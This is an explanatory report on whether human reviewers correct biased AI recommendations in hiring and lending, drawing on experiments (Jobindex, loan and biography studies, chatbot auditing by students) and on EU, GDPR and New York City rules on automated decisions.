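The monthly ratio compares recruiters' choices with all the CVs online, regardless of occupation. Men make up 81% of the people whose CVs Jobindex classifies under electricians, so a month with many advertisements for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated male and female electricians equally. The ratio alone, whether it is 0.85 or 1, therefore can't prove whether recruiters were biased against women.

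Kaya and Bogers also compared men's and women's contact rates within each of 87 job categories. Women had the higher rate in only 13. The ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications, 0.87 in nursing and midwifery, 1.39 in executive management and 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, though the last figure is very uncertain. Even these categories are broad, and the researchers did not compare the qualifications of the men and women in them. They also did not report whether recruiters' corrections varied in size by category.

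Jobindex recruiters rarely learn whom the employer hired, but they do see how many of the candidates they contact respond positively. Jobs for which recruiters contacted relatively more women had very slightly more positive responses, so doing this did not seem to reduce candidates' interest. Employers might still have rejected those candidates. The study also measured only gender, so the same recruiters could have passed on or added bias against immigrants or older people.

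### How to correct a gender gap without seeing gender

Recruiters could have reduced the gender gap without trying to, if the software undervalued candidates with a trait that is more common among women. Suppose 20 men and 20 women in the database would make equally good bookkeepers. Four of the men and ten of the women have a two-year break in their CVs, and the software leaves out everyone with such a break. It recommends 16 men and 10 women, or 0.63 women per man. A recruiter who isn't thinking about gender, but knows that the break is irrelevant, searches the database and adds half of the people left out, two men and five women. This raises the ratio to 0.83.

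Recruiters may also have known or guessed some candidates' gender. Jobindex removed names and photos from the short summaries in the search results, but recruiters could click on a summary for more detail. A full CV can contain clues such as membership of a women's network. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not.

The ratio was 0.65 among the candidates whose summaries recruiters saw on the list, 0.74 among those they clicked on and 0.79 among those they contacted. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came when recruiters had only a summary without a name or photo. When they skipped the list, almost all of the improvement came after they had clicked. Recruiters may still have corrected the bias deliberately, because a summary can suggest gender, for example through a person's occupation.

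In the European experiment with bank and personnel staff, people weakened the AI's bias by ignoring its advice in general. That cannot explain the Jobindex result. A recruiter who ignored the ranking and picked people from the list at random would have ended up with a ratio of about 0.66, the same as the list's. The recruiters' actual choices reached 0.79, so something about how they judged candidates favoured women more than the software did.

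A randomised experiment in the United States supports the idea that hiding names can make people's own judgements fairer. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, asked 507 tech-sector workers, most with hiring experience, to score real applicants for a web developer job. Each worker scored two men and two women from 0 to 100, knowing the scores would affect who got the job.

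When evaluators saw first names, they gave men an average of 74.5 points and women 71.6. When the researchers hid the names, the gap almost disappeared. A third group saw the names plus a score from an AI system that rated men and women about equally. This group gave men only about one point more than women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On average, the gap between men's and women's scores was not clearly smaller when evaluators saw the AI scores, which weakens the evidence that those scores reduced bias. The gap was clearly smaller near the top of the scale, where small differences decide who gets an offer. The AI scores helped most with evaluators who believed that men are better web developers. These evaluators scored women 5.6 points lower than men without the AI scores, but the gap was about half a point with them. Evaluators did not simply copy the system, since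 only 8% of all the scores given with AI were within five points of its own.

Even-handed advice may not always help women and men equally. In *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?*, Getahun, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that high AI scores raised participants' ratings of male candidates more than their ratings of female candidates. Participants' attitudes to gender also affected their ratings. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

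### What balanced lists can and can't do

An employer could give recruiters a list with equal numbers of men and women instead of relying on them to correct a biased one. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested such lists with more than 4,900 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants read eight fictional profiles and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend looking for, say, a plumber or a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned male and female names to the profiles, so qualifications couldn't explain a preference for either gender.

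When the list had four men and four women, participants showed no clear gender bias in 10 of 14 professions. Women made up 50% of the plumbers they chose, although only 3.5% of American plumbers are women. In the other four professions, women made up 58% of the nannies chosen, 60% of the obstetrician-gynaecologists, 47% of the urologists and 45% of the dermatologists. Female participants chose women as nannies and gynaecologists more often than chance would predict, even when women made up only a quarter of the list.

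About 100 people judged each balanced list, so the experiment could easily miss a bias of two or three percentage points. In some of the balanced results, male and female participants also had opposite preferences that offset each other. Peng and colleagues report that bias disappeared when they counted only each person's first choice, but that left fewer choices to count. Women still got 59% of the first places for gynaecologists, almost the same as their share of all four places.

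In several professions, participants also chose women roughly in proportion to their share of an unbalanced list. For example, if two of the eight software engineers listed were women, about a quarter of those chosen were women. Among the people the Jobindex recruiters contacted from their list, however, women made up a larger share than among the people they saw on it.

A balanced shortlist doesn't guarantee balanced hiring either, even if the manager making the final choice is unbiased. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for ten jobs, and equal shares of both groups are excellent. The software shortlists the ten best men and the ten best women. Because fewer women applied, it has to go further down the ranking to find ten. If the manager judges people exactly as the software does, they will hire about seven men and three women, the same as without balancing. If the manager's judgement has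 nothing in common with the software's, they will hire about five of each.

In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) analyzed nearly 800,000 applications to eight American technology companies. They trained one model to predict whom the companies' screeners had let through and another to predict whom the managers had chosen after a first interview. They then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. On average, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who would pass the interview. In engineering and technical jobs, where screeners and managers agreed more than in most fields, women made up 23% of applicants and only 36% of those who would pass.

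In this simulation, women's share fell from 50% to 41% even though the managers treated men and women alike, so an employer that saw the drop might wrongly accuse them of bias. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest choosing a balanced shortlist of men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In their simulations, this increased the number of women hired with little loss of quality. But the simulations can't show how managers would react to a balanced list. Some might assume that the women were on it only because of their gender and judge them more harshly.

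### Two models that affected people differently

A balanced list can still come with biased advice about whom to choose from it. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), participants read eight real online biographies and tried to pick the four that belonged to members of a given profession. The other four came from a similar profession; for example, participants looking for surgeons also saw physicians. Each profession had equal numbers of men and women. The researchers removed names as far as they could, but pronouns such as "she" remained, so participants could often tell a person's gender.

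Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a simple model based on which words appeared in the biography, from a more complex neural network, or from a random picker. The recommendations were displayed the same way, and participants didn't know which system had produced them.

The researchers measured bias as the share of women correctly identified minus the share of men. The table shows this gap in percentage points for three of the six professions. An asterisk marks statistically significant gaps.

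| Profession | People alone | Word model alone | People with word model | Neural network alone | People with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9* | +23* | +15* | +11* | +3 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −16* | −16* | −7* | −3 |
| Teacher | +10* | +4 | +7 | +3 | +2 |

People who used the word model identified male surgeons much more often than female ones, as the model did. Those who used the neural network showed no significant bias in any of the six professions, even though the network on its own had a significant gap for paralegals, surgeons and physicians. The paper's text, however, says the network had no significant gap.

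One reason may be that people were more willing to follow the word model when it was wrong. They accepted 70% to 81% of its mistakes, depending on the profession, compared with 50% to 66% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that the word model's recommendations were easier to make sense of. But participants received no explanation of any recommendation, and the experiment didn't test why they found one model more convincing.

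The claim that the neural network reduced human bias is also uncertain. The gap for paralegals fell from nine points, which was significant, to three, which wasn't, but the researchers did not test whether the fall itself could be chance. The gap for teachers was also smaller, at three points, among people given random advice, which can't have contained any useful information about the teachers. For surgeons, however, people given random advice had a significant gap of 13 points in favour of men.

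People chose correctly 52% to 61% of the time on their own, 61% to 70% with the neural network, and 66% to 75% with the word model. An employer that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the word model, which passed on more bias than the neural network.

### Can reviewers learn to correct a biased system?

Most participants in such experiments never find out whether their choices were right. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021) gave 63 business students that feedback. The students judged 100 real loan applications in ten rounds of ten. In each round, they made their decisions, saw an AI system's predictions and could then change their minds. Afterwards they learned how each loan had turned out and how often they and the AI had been right. They earned 20 cents for a correct decision and lost 40 cents for approving a bad loan.

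The researchers randomly labelled half the applicants "Purple" and the other half "Orange", so students had no existing prejudices about either group. For 35 students, the AI rejected 60% of good Purple loans but only 20% of good Orange ones. It also approved 60% of bad Orange loans but only 20% of bad Purple ones. For the other 28 students, the AI made each kind of mistake 20% of the time for both groups.

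Students who used the biased AI passed on only part of its bias. Their gap between the groups in wrongly rejected loans was eight percentage points larger than among students who used the unbiased AI, and their gap in wrongly approved loans was about ten points larger. The biased AI's own gaps were 40 points. Students also got better at working with it. They did worse than the AI in the first five rounds, but in the last five their decisions would have earned a lender an average of $4,546 more per round than the AI's.

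It is less clear what the students learned. The biased AI was right only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the unbiased one, so students could have noticed that their system was often wrong and relied on it less without noticing that its mistakes hurt one group. Their answers afterwards fit this explanation, because they trusted the biased AI less than other students trusted the unbiased one but rated it almost as fair. The researchers also measured improvement over time mainly in profit. They found that students were less biased than the biased AI, especially in the later rounds, but did not directly test how quickly the students' bias fell.

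Learning would probably be harder at work. The students saw within minutes how every loan had turned out, including those they had rejected. Banks and Jobindex recruiters don't get such complete feedback.

Kaya and Bogers found that the ratio rose over the 27 months in jobs where recruiters used the list, and suggest that recruiters were learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio for the software's recommendations in these jobs also rose, even though Jobindex didn't retrain the model during the study. So at least part of the change must have come from something else, such as a different mix of jobs or CVs.

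Experience with AI can also make reviewers worse. Recruiters told Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) that generative AI had made them only marginally more efficient, and the researchers warn that recruiters are losing skills they need to oversee decisions. The recruiters at Jobindex still searched the database themselves after using the list. Someone who only approves recommendations gets less practice at finding people the software missed.

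## Whether explanations help reviewers see bias

Organisations can show reviewers the reasons for each recommendation, which the Dutch benefit officials never saw. They usually do this with a feature explanation, which lists the inputs to a decision and the weight each one had. The grades that bank and personnel staff saw in the European experiment were a simple version of this kind of explanation.

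### How an accurate explanation can hide gender

Suppose a nurse applies for a loan. The lender's software adds up points for and against her and recommends approval if the total is above zero. The table shows the feature explanations she would get from two systems.

| Input | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount: $9,000 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Occupation: nurse | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Employment: full-time | +0.3 | +0.3 |
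| Gender: female | −0.6 | not used |
| University: Bryn Mawr College | not used | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If the systems are logistic regressions, a common type of statistical model, a total of *t* means a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−*t*) that she will repay on time. Her total of −0.2 gives a probability of 45%. Without the last item, her total would have been +0.4, which gives 60%, and both systems would have recommended approval.

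A loan officer who reads the first list can see that the applicant was denied the loan because of her gender. The second list mentions only her college, Bryn Mawr. It is accurate, but it doesn't say that Bryn Mawr is a women's college, and an officer who doesn't know this may assume that it is a weak one. If the next applicant is a woman who went to a mixed college, her explanation will show no sign of the problem.

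### An experiment with gender and women's colleges

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice these two kinds of bias. They recruited 369 Americans online, who were not loan officers, and asked them to predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time. Excluding people who failed more than one attention check left 350 participants.

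The loan records came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers added each applicant's gender and university. They assigned gender so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time, to imitate historically biased data. One model used gender, and another used university and learned to rate applicants from women's colleges lower.

Each participant judged ten applicants with the help of one of the models. The AI predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. Of the participants, 206 also saw a feature explanation for each prediction, and 144 did not.

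All participants then learned that the AI had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of the participants whose applicants had a university listed also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others read only a general warning that software can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows how each kind of information changed participants' rating of the AI's fairness (on a five-point scale), the share of women they expected to repay on time, and the ratio of women's rate to men's. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

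| Information added | Input shown | Fairness rating | Women's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Gender | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| Explanations | University | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| Four-fifths result, without explanations | Gender | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Four-fifths result, without explanations | University | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
| Four-fifths result and college chart, without explanations | University | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
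| Four-fifths result, with explanations | Gender | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| Four-fifths result, with explanations | University | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| Four-fifths result and college chart, with explanations | University | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

Participants whose explanations showed gender noticed the bias and rated the AI as much less fair, but they copied more of the bias, predicting on-time repayment for fewer women than participants without explanations did. Participants whose explanations showed university also copied more of the bias, but didn't notice it.

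Participants' written comments suggest that the explanations gave them a reason to agree with the AI. Without explanations, participants judged the colleges for themselves, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some adopted the AI's opinion and wrote that a graduate of a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

Showing people a chart of the link between colleges and gender helped most when they also had explanations, because they could then see where the AI had marked an applicant down for attending a women's college. Without explanations, the chart made people think less of the AI but did not clearly change their decisions.

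However, the extra information mostly undid harm that the explanations had caused. When Goyal and colleagues compared participants who had both with participants who had neither, the ratio differed by no more than 0.03 in either direction, which could easily be chance. In every condition, people's decisions were still more equal than the AI's.

Three features of the design make the results harder to interpret. The researchers counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the AI, although some participants chose it because they had noticed the bias, so the figures may understate how much people resisted. Everyone learned about the four-fifths result, so some of the improvement in the second round could have come from practice. The researchers had made women more likely to pay late in the study, so following the AI also made participants slightly more accurate. A ratio of 1 is the right target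 only if the difference in late payment is treated as a product of past bias.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a formal method for identifying which inputs act as unjustified proxies in a single decision, and demonstrates it with examples from a German credit dataset. The method needs background knowledge that links inputs to protected groups, as the college chart did. Someone has to find out that Bryn Mawr is a women's college before the method can flag it.

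### When highlighting gender leads to more overrides

In another experiment, showing people that an AI system relied on gender made the results more equal. For *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) recruited 600 people online and asked them to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

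A third of the participants saw only the AI's recommendations. Another third also saw highlighted words related to gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The rest saw the recommendations with highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten".

The highlights came from two real models, each trained on only one of these vocabularies. The researchers chose biographies that both models labelled the same way, so everyone got the same recommendations. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed stereotypes. The AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

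Participants who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness 2.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.53 among those who saw job-related words. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the study, that those who saw gendered words were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI. Participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest.

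These extra overrides spread mistakes more evenly between women and men. Without highlights, participants wrongly labelled 41% of female professors as teachers, compared with 22% of male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19 percentage points to 10, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

But participants did not get better at finding the AI's mistakes. They were right 57% to 59% of the time in all three groups, with no significant difference. The gap narrowed partly because participants labelled more male professors as teachers, and the separate changes for men and women were only marginally significant.

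The mix of biographies explains how this could happen. Of the six women the AI labelled as teachers, three were teachers and three were professors. In a group of 100 such women, 50 would be professors. If reviewers changed ten of the labels at random, they would correct five and make five others wrong. Their accuracy would stay the same, but fewer female professors would be labelled as teachers. If the AI had been right about 90 of the women, ten random changes would correct one label and make nine others wrong.

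The job-related highlights are more worrying, because they made equally stereotyped recommendations look fair. A company could exploit this by designing explanations that hide a system's use of gender, which researchers call "fairwashing". Even an accurate explanation can mislead, because a model that uses only job-related words, as the second one did, can still make stereotyped recommendations.

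Goyal and colleagues found that showing gender made decisions less equal, whereas Schoeffer and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that the loan explanations in Goyal's study listed gender beside seemingly legitimate inputs such as occupation, so people who disliked the use of gender could still find other grounds for rejecting a woman. People reviewing the biographies in Schoeffer's study saw little except gendered words. Neither experiment tested whether this caused the difference, and the studies also used different tasks and measures of fairness.

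### Newer kinds of explanation

Researchers have recently tried explanations that show more than a list of inputs. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. The researchers took criminal histories from Florida and assigned each one to a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman, so that any difference in treatment would come from the participants or the AI.

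Participants made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone.

This is the most encouraging result so far, but it doesn't show that people can correct a biased system. The recommendations were balanced between groups, so reviewers could have made fairer decisions just by following them. Adding the chart improved fairness only marginally over balanced recommendations alone. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the charts contained no real information about the AI. The charts may have worked mainly as a reminder to be fair.

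Explanations written by language models can help people find ordinary mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, an American law-school entrance exam. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer got the question right 27.5% of the time. The figure was 36.2% with explanations written by experts and 47.5% with explanations written by a language model. The language model's explanations also made people more likely to accept correct answers, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

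An exam question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, but a loan file doesn't show how the system treated other applicants. Even on the exam, people given the best explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking, notes that research on how explanations affect people's reliance on AI has produced conflicting results, and that fluent text can persuade people to accept wrong answers.

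A written explanation may also have little to do with the real cause of a decision. The points in the nurse's table are the arithmetic behind her rejection, whereas a language model's explanation is more text that the model has generated. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tests language models on anonymised résumés, cites earlier research showing that such explanations can justify a biased decision without revealing what caused it. A language model that marked the nurse down for her college might write that $9,000 is a lot for someone with her income. The loan officer could agree with that and still not know whether a man would have got the same answer.

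### Noticing a mistake and correcting it

Reviewers who have the information they need may still let mistakes through, depending on how much work a correction takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The task resembles work accountants do on sustainability reports, but the participants were not accountants, and the study measured ordinary errors rather than group bias.

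Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Recruiters who have to justify every override in writing might likewise override fewer recommendations, both good and bad.

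A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants surveyed at least a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which favoured sceptical reviewers. The same scepticism could do more harm than good with a system that is right 95% of the time.

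The type of mistake made a large difference too. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, both of which they could find by looking at the table. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. Bias through a proxy is probably closer to this last type, because reviewers have to know something that isn't on the screen to notice it.

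### When an AI assistant does the assessing

Reviewers can also get help from a second AI system that looks for problems in the first. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 university students tested a shopping chatbot by trying to provoke harmful or misleading answers. Most had never done such testing before. The researchers call the students "auditors", though they were checking a chatbot rather than a company's accounts.

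Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI assistants. About half started with the assistants. One assistant suggested messages to send to the chatbot. Another read the conversation, flagged possible failures, assigned each to one of eight categories, including bias, and rated its severity. A third drafted a report. The students made the final decisions on the category, the severity and the report.

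The students rarely changed much of what the second assistant suggested. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same category in 96% of these and the same severity rating in 81%. Of 160 reports submitted when drafting help was available, 150 were unedited drafts. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

Agreement could mean that the assistant was right. But Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attacks, while the assistant flagged 275. Some of the other flags may have concerned minor problems or failures that the student wasn't trying to provoke, but several students complained that the assistant flagged harmless answers. Students also rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with AI help, compared with 14% without it. They sent different messages when they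 had help, so the assistant's ratings may explain only part of this increase.

The help was still useful. The average student's success rate in provoking failures rose from 4% to 14%, and some students said the assistant had caught safety problems they would have missed. An organisation could keep this benefit and get a more independent judgement by having reviewers record their own assessment first, as in the protocol Huang and colleagues proposed for accountants.

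### What one case can show and what needs group figures

A feature explanation can reveal problems in a single file. A loan officer can see that the system used gender, which American law forbids in lending decisions, or that it listed a full-time nurse as unemployed. The officer can also see that an applicant lost points for something irrelevant in her case, such as a temporary drop in income.

However, a system may treat women and men unequally even if gender isn't on the list, and it may use gender without leaving women worse off. Schoeffer and colleagues point to earlier research in which using characteristics such as gender helped disadvantaged groups. For example, a system that knows an applicant's gender might learn that a career break is a weaker warning sign for women than for men, and take fewer points off women who have had one.

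The lender has to compare many decisions to find out how the groups fare. Suppose 100 women and 100 men who are equally likely to repay apply to the nurse's second lender, and half the women went to women's colleges. The system approves 60% of the men, 60% of the women from mixed colleges and 30% of the women from women's colleges. Women's overall approval rate is 45%, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.75. No single explanation contains this ratio, and the explanations for three-quarters of the applicants don't involve a women's college.

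The loan officer can't tell from the ratio which of the 55 rejected women should have got a loan. The participants in Goyal and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty, because they knew that the AI approved too few women but saw the applicants one at a time. The lender, however, can score all 200 applicants again without using their university and see whether women's approval rate rises to 60%. If it does, the lender has found the cause and can remove it for every applicant, including those whose files no officer would have questioned.

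## Laws and standards that rely on a human reviewer

The lender in the last example could find its bias by scoring all 200 applicants again without using their university. Few laws on automated decisions require a check like that, and most rely on a person who can step in. These laws differ in when they apply, what that person must be able to do, and whether anyone has to measure the results after review.

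### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment without human intervention.

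An organisation may still let software decide alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't cover decisions in which a person has a real part. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, even a nominal one. European data protection authorities tried to close that loophole in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture, so a bank clerk who can only click "confirm" doesn't count.

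*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked what data SCHUFA held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how much weight each had. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

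The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. This would have left a gap in the law, because OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because lenders generally don't have that information.

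The Court's test concerns how much the score influences the outcome, not how hard employees work, so a bank employee's signature doesn't settle whether software made the decision. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks, and employees at both read every file. Employees refuse 985 people at the first bank and 600 at the second. The score seems to determine the outcome at the first bank but not at the second, even if employees at the first had good reasons for most of their refusals.

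The Court didn't say where between 600 and 985 the line falls. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A lender that behaves differently could therefore argue that the judgment doesn't apply to the scores it uses.

Neither Article 22 nor the judgment requires anyone to compare outcomes for different groups after human review. The GDPR's preamble comes closest, in a passage about using suitable statistical procedures and preventing discriminatory effects. The CJEU said that a national law authorising automated decisions must include such measures. But these measures concern the automated processing, so a company could test its score without checking how bank employees used it.

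Article 22 also doesn't specify what a reviewer must know. OQ has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind her score, but an employee who handles her objection does not. That employee could be as poorly informed as the Dutch officials who never learned why the software had selected a claim.

### What the AI Act will require of reviewers

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose, so adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system outside the Act. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for uses listed in Annex III. The list covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, software that assesses people's creditworthiness (except to detect financial fraud), and systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, such as the Dutch risk score. Bookkeeping software and systems that help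 auditors estimate a bank's loan losses are not on the list. According to the Act's preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative procedures also don't count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

The AI Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. Software that converts CVs to a standard layout could qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks applicants by their likely job performance could not, even if a recruiter reads every CV and makes the final choice.

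Article 14 deals with the design of the system. The company that supplies it, called the provider, must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

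Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank or employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would rule out a reviewer who is nominally in charge but has no power to change the result. It may also rule out one who has that power but gets only 20 seconds per file, depending on how courts and regulators interpret "support".

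The Act requires only that reviewers be able to keep in mind that they may rely too readily on the system's output, a tendency called automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since bank and personnel staff who had just read that their AI could lead them to discriminate followed its recommendations as often as others followed those of a fair AI. A company could warn every recruiter about automation bias and still have recruiters who accept biased recommendations.

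When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by their face, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require this for rejecting a job applicant or refusing a loan.

### The postponement to December 2027

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to hiring or credit systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July and in force since 27 July, moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date, and the National Law Review confirms that the new date applies to AI used in employment and credit assessment.

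A provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to private employers in 2029 without meeting them. This gives providers a reason to leave an old design alone, even when fixing its bias might require a significant change.

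Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The July amendment added that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so in December 2026 a rejected applicant in the EU can contest a decision that software made alone. The applicant can't yet rely on the AI Act's requirement that a reviewer be competent.

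### Who has to measure bias under the AI Act

Several provisions of the AI Act come close to requiring a check of reviewed decisions.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Examine the data used to train and test the system for possible bias, and take steps to correct it | Anything reviewers do later |
| 13 | Provider | Tell deployers, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups | The difference between the system's output and the final decision |
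| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months | Final decisions, if reviewers record them elsewhere |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Assess the risks to fundamental rights before first use, and describe the human oversight | Actual results, and most private employers |

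Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to monitor a system according to its provider's instructions, so it could require them to compare men's and women's selection rates after review if the instructions call for it. But the provider writes the instructions, and may not want to give its customers extra work or a reason to doubt the product. And banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

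Another obstacle used to be that the GDPR restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin and health. A new article, 4a, lets deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data wouldn't be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An employer in Berlin could use this article to find out whether its recruiters reject more Black applicants than the software recommends, but the article expressly doesn't require employers to check.

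The GDPR's restriction on using especially sensitive data does not cover sex or nationality, so it was never a reason for employers to avoid comparing men with women, or Germans with Italians.

### How New York employers can avoid a bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, which includes calculating selection rates. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. According to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the law was one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. Applicants can ask for an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

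Human review can take a tool outside New York City's Local Law 144, although the law doesn't require a human reviewer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* explains that the law covers a tool only if it produces something like a score, ranking or recommendation that "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. The city's rules narrowly define this as cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement.

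An employer can therefore argue that it doesn't need an audit because its recruiters also consider other things. Suppose a company gives an AI score a weight of 30%, a written test 35% and a recruiter's rating of experience 35%. The AI score has the lowest weight, so the company could say the law doesn't apply. But a score's weight isn't the same as its influence on the decision, as two of the company's applicants show.

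| Applicant | AI score | Written test | Recruiter's rating | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 50 | 75 | 75 | 67.5 |
| Paul | 90 | 70 | 70 | 76.0 |

Maria did better on the test and impressed the recruiter more, but Paul gets the interview because of the AI score. This will happen often if the AI's scores range from 20 to 95 while most people's test scores and recruiter ratings fall between 65 and 80. The SCHUFA judgment would be harder to avoid in this way, because the Court asked how often a low score led to rejection in practice rather than what weight the lender gave it.

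Recruiters who see only a recommendation have no weights. In the American résumé experiment, severe bias in the recommendations substantially changed people's choices, even though they could choose freely. An employer could therefore be wrong even if it honestly believes that its recruiters decide for themselves and that the recommendation is a minor factor.

### What the New York audits calculate

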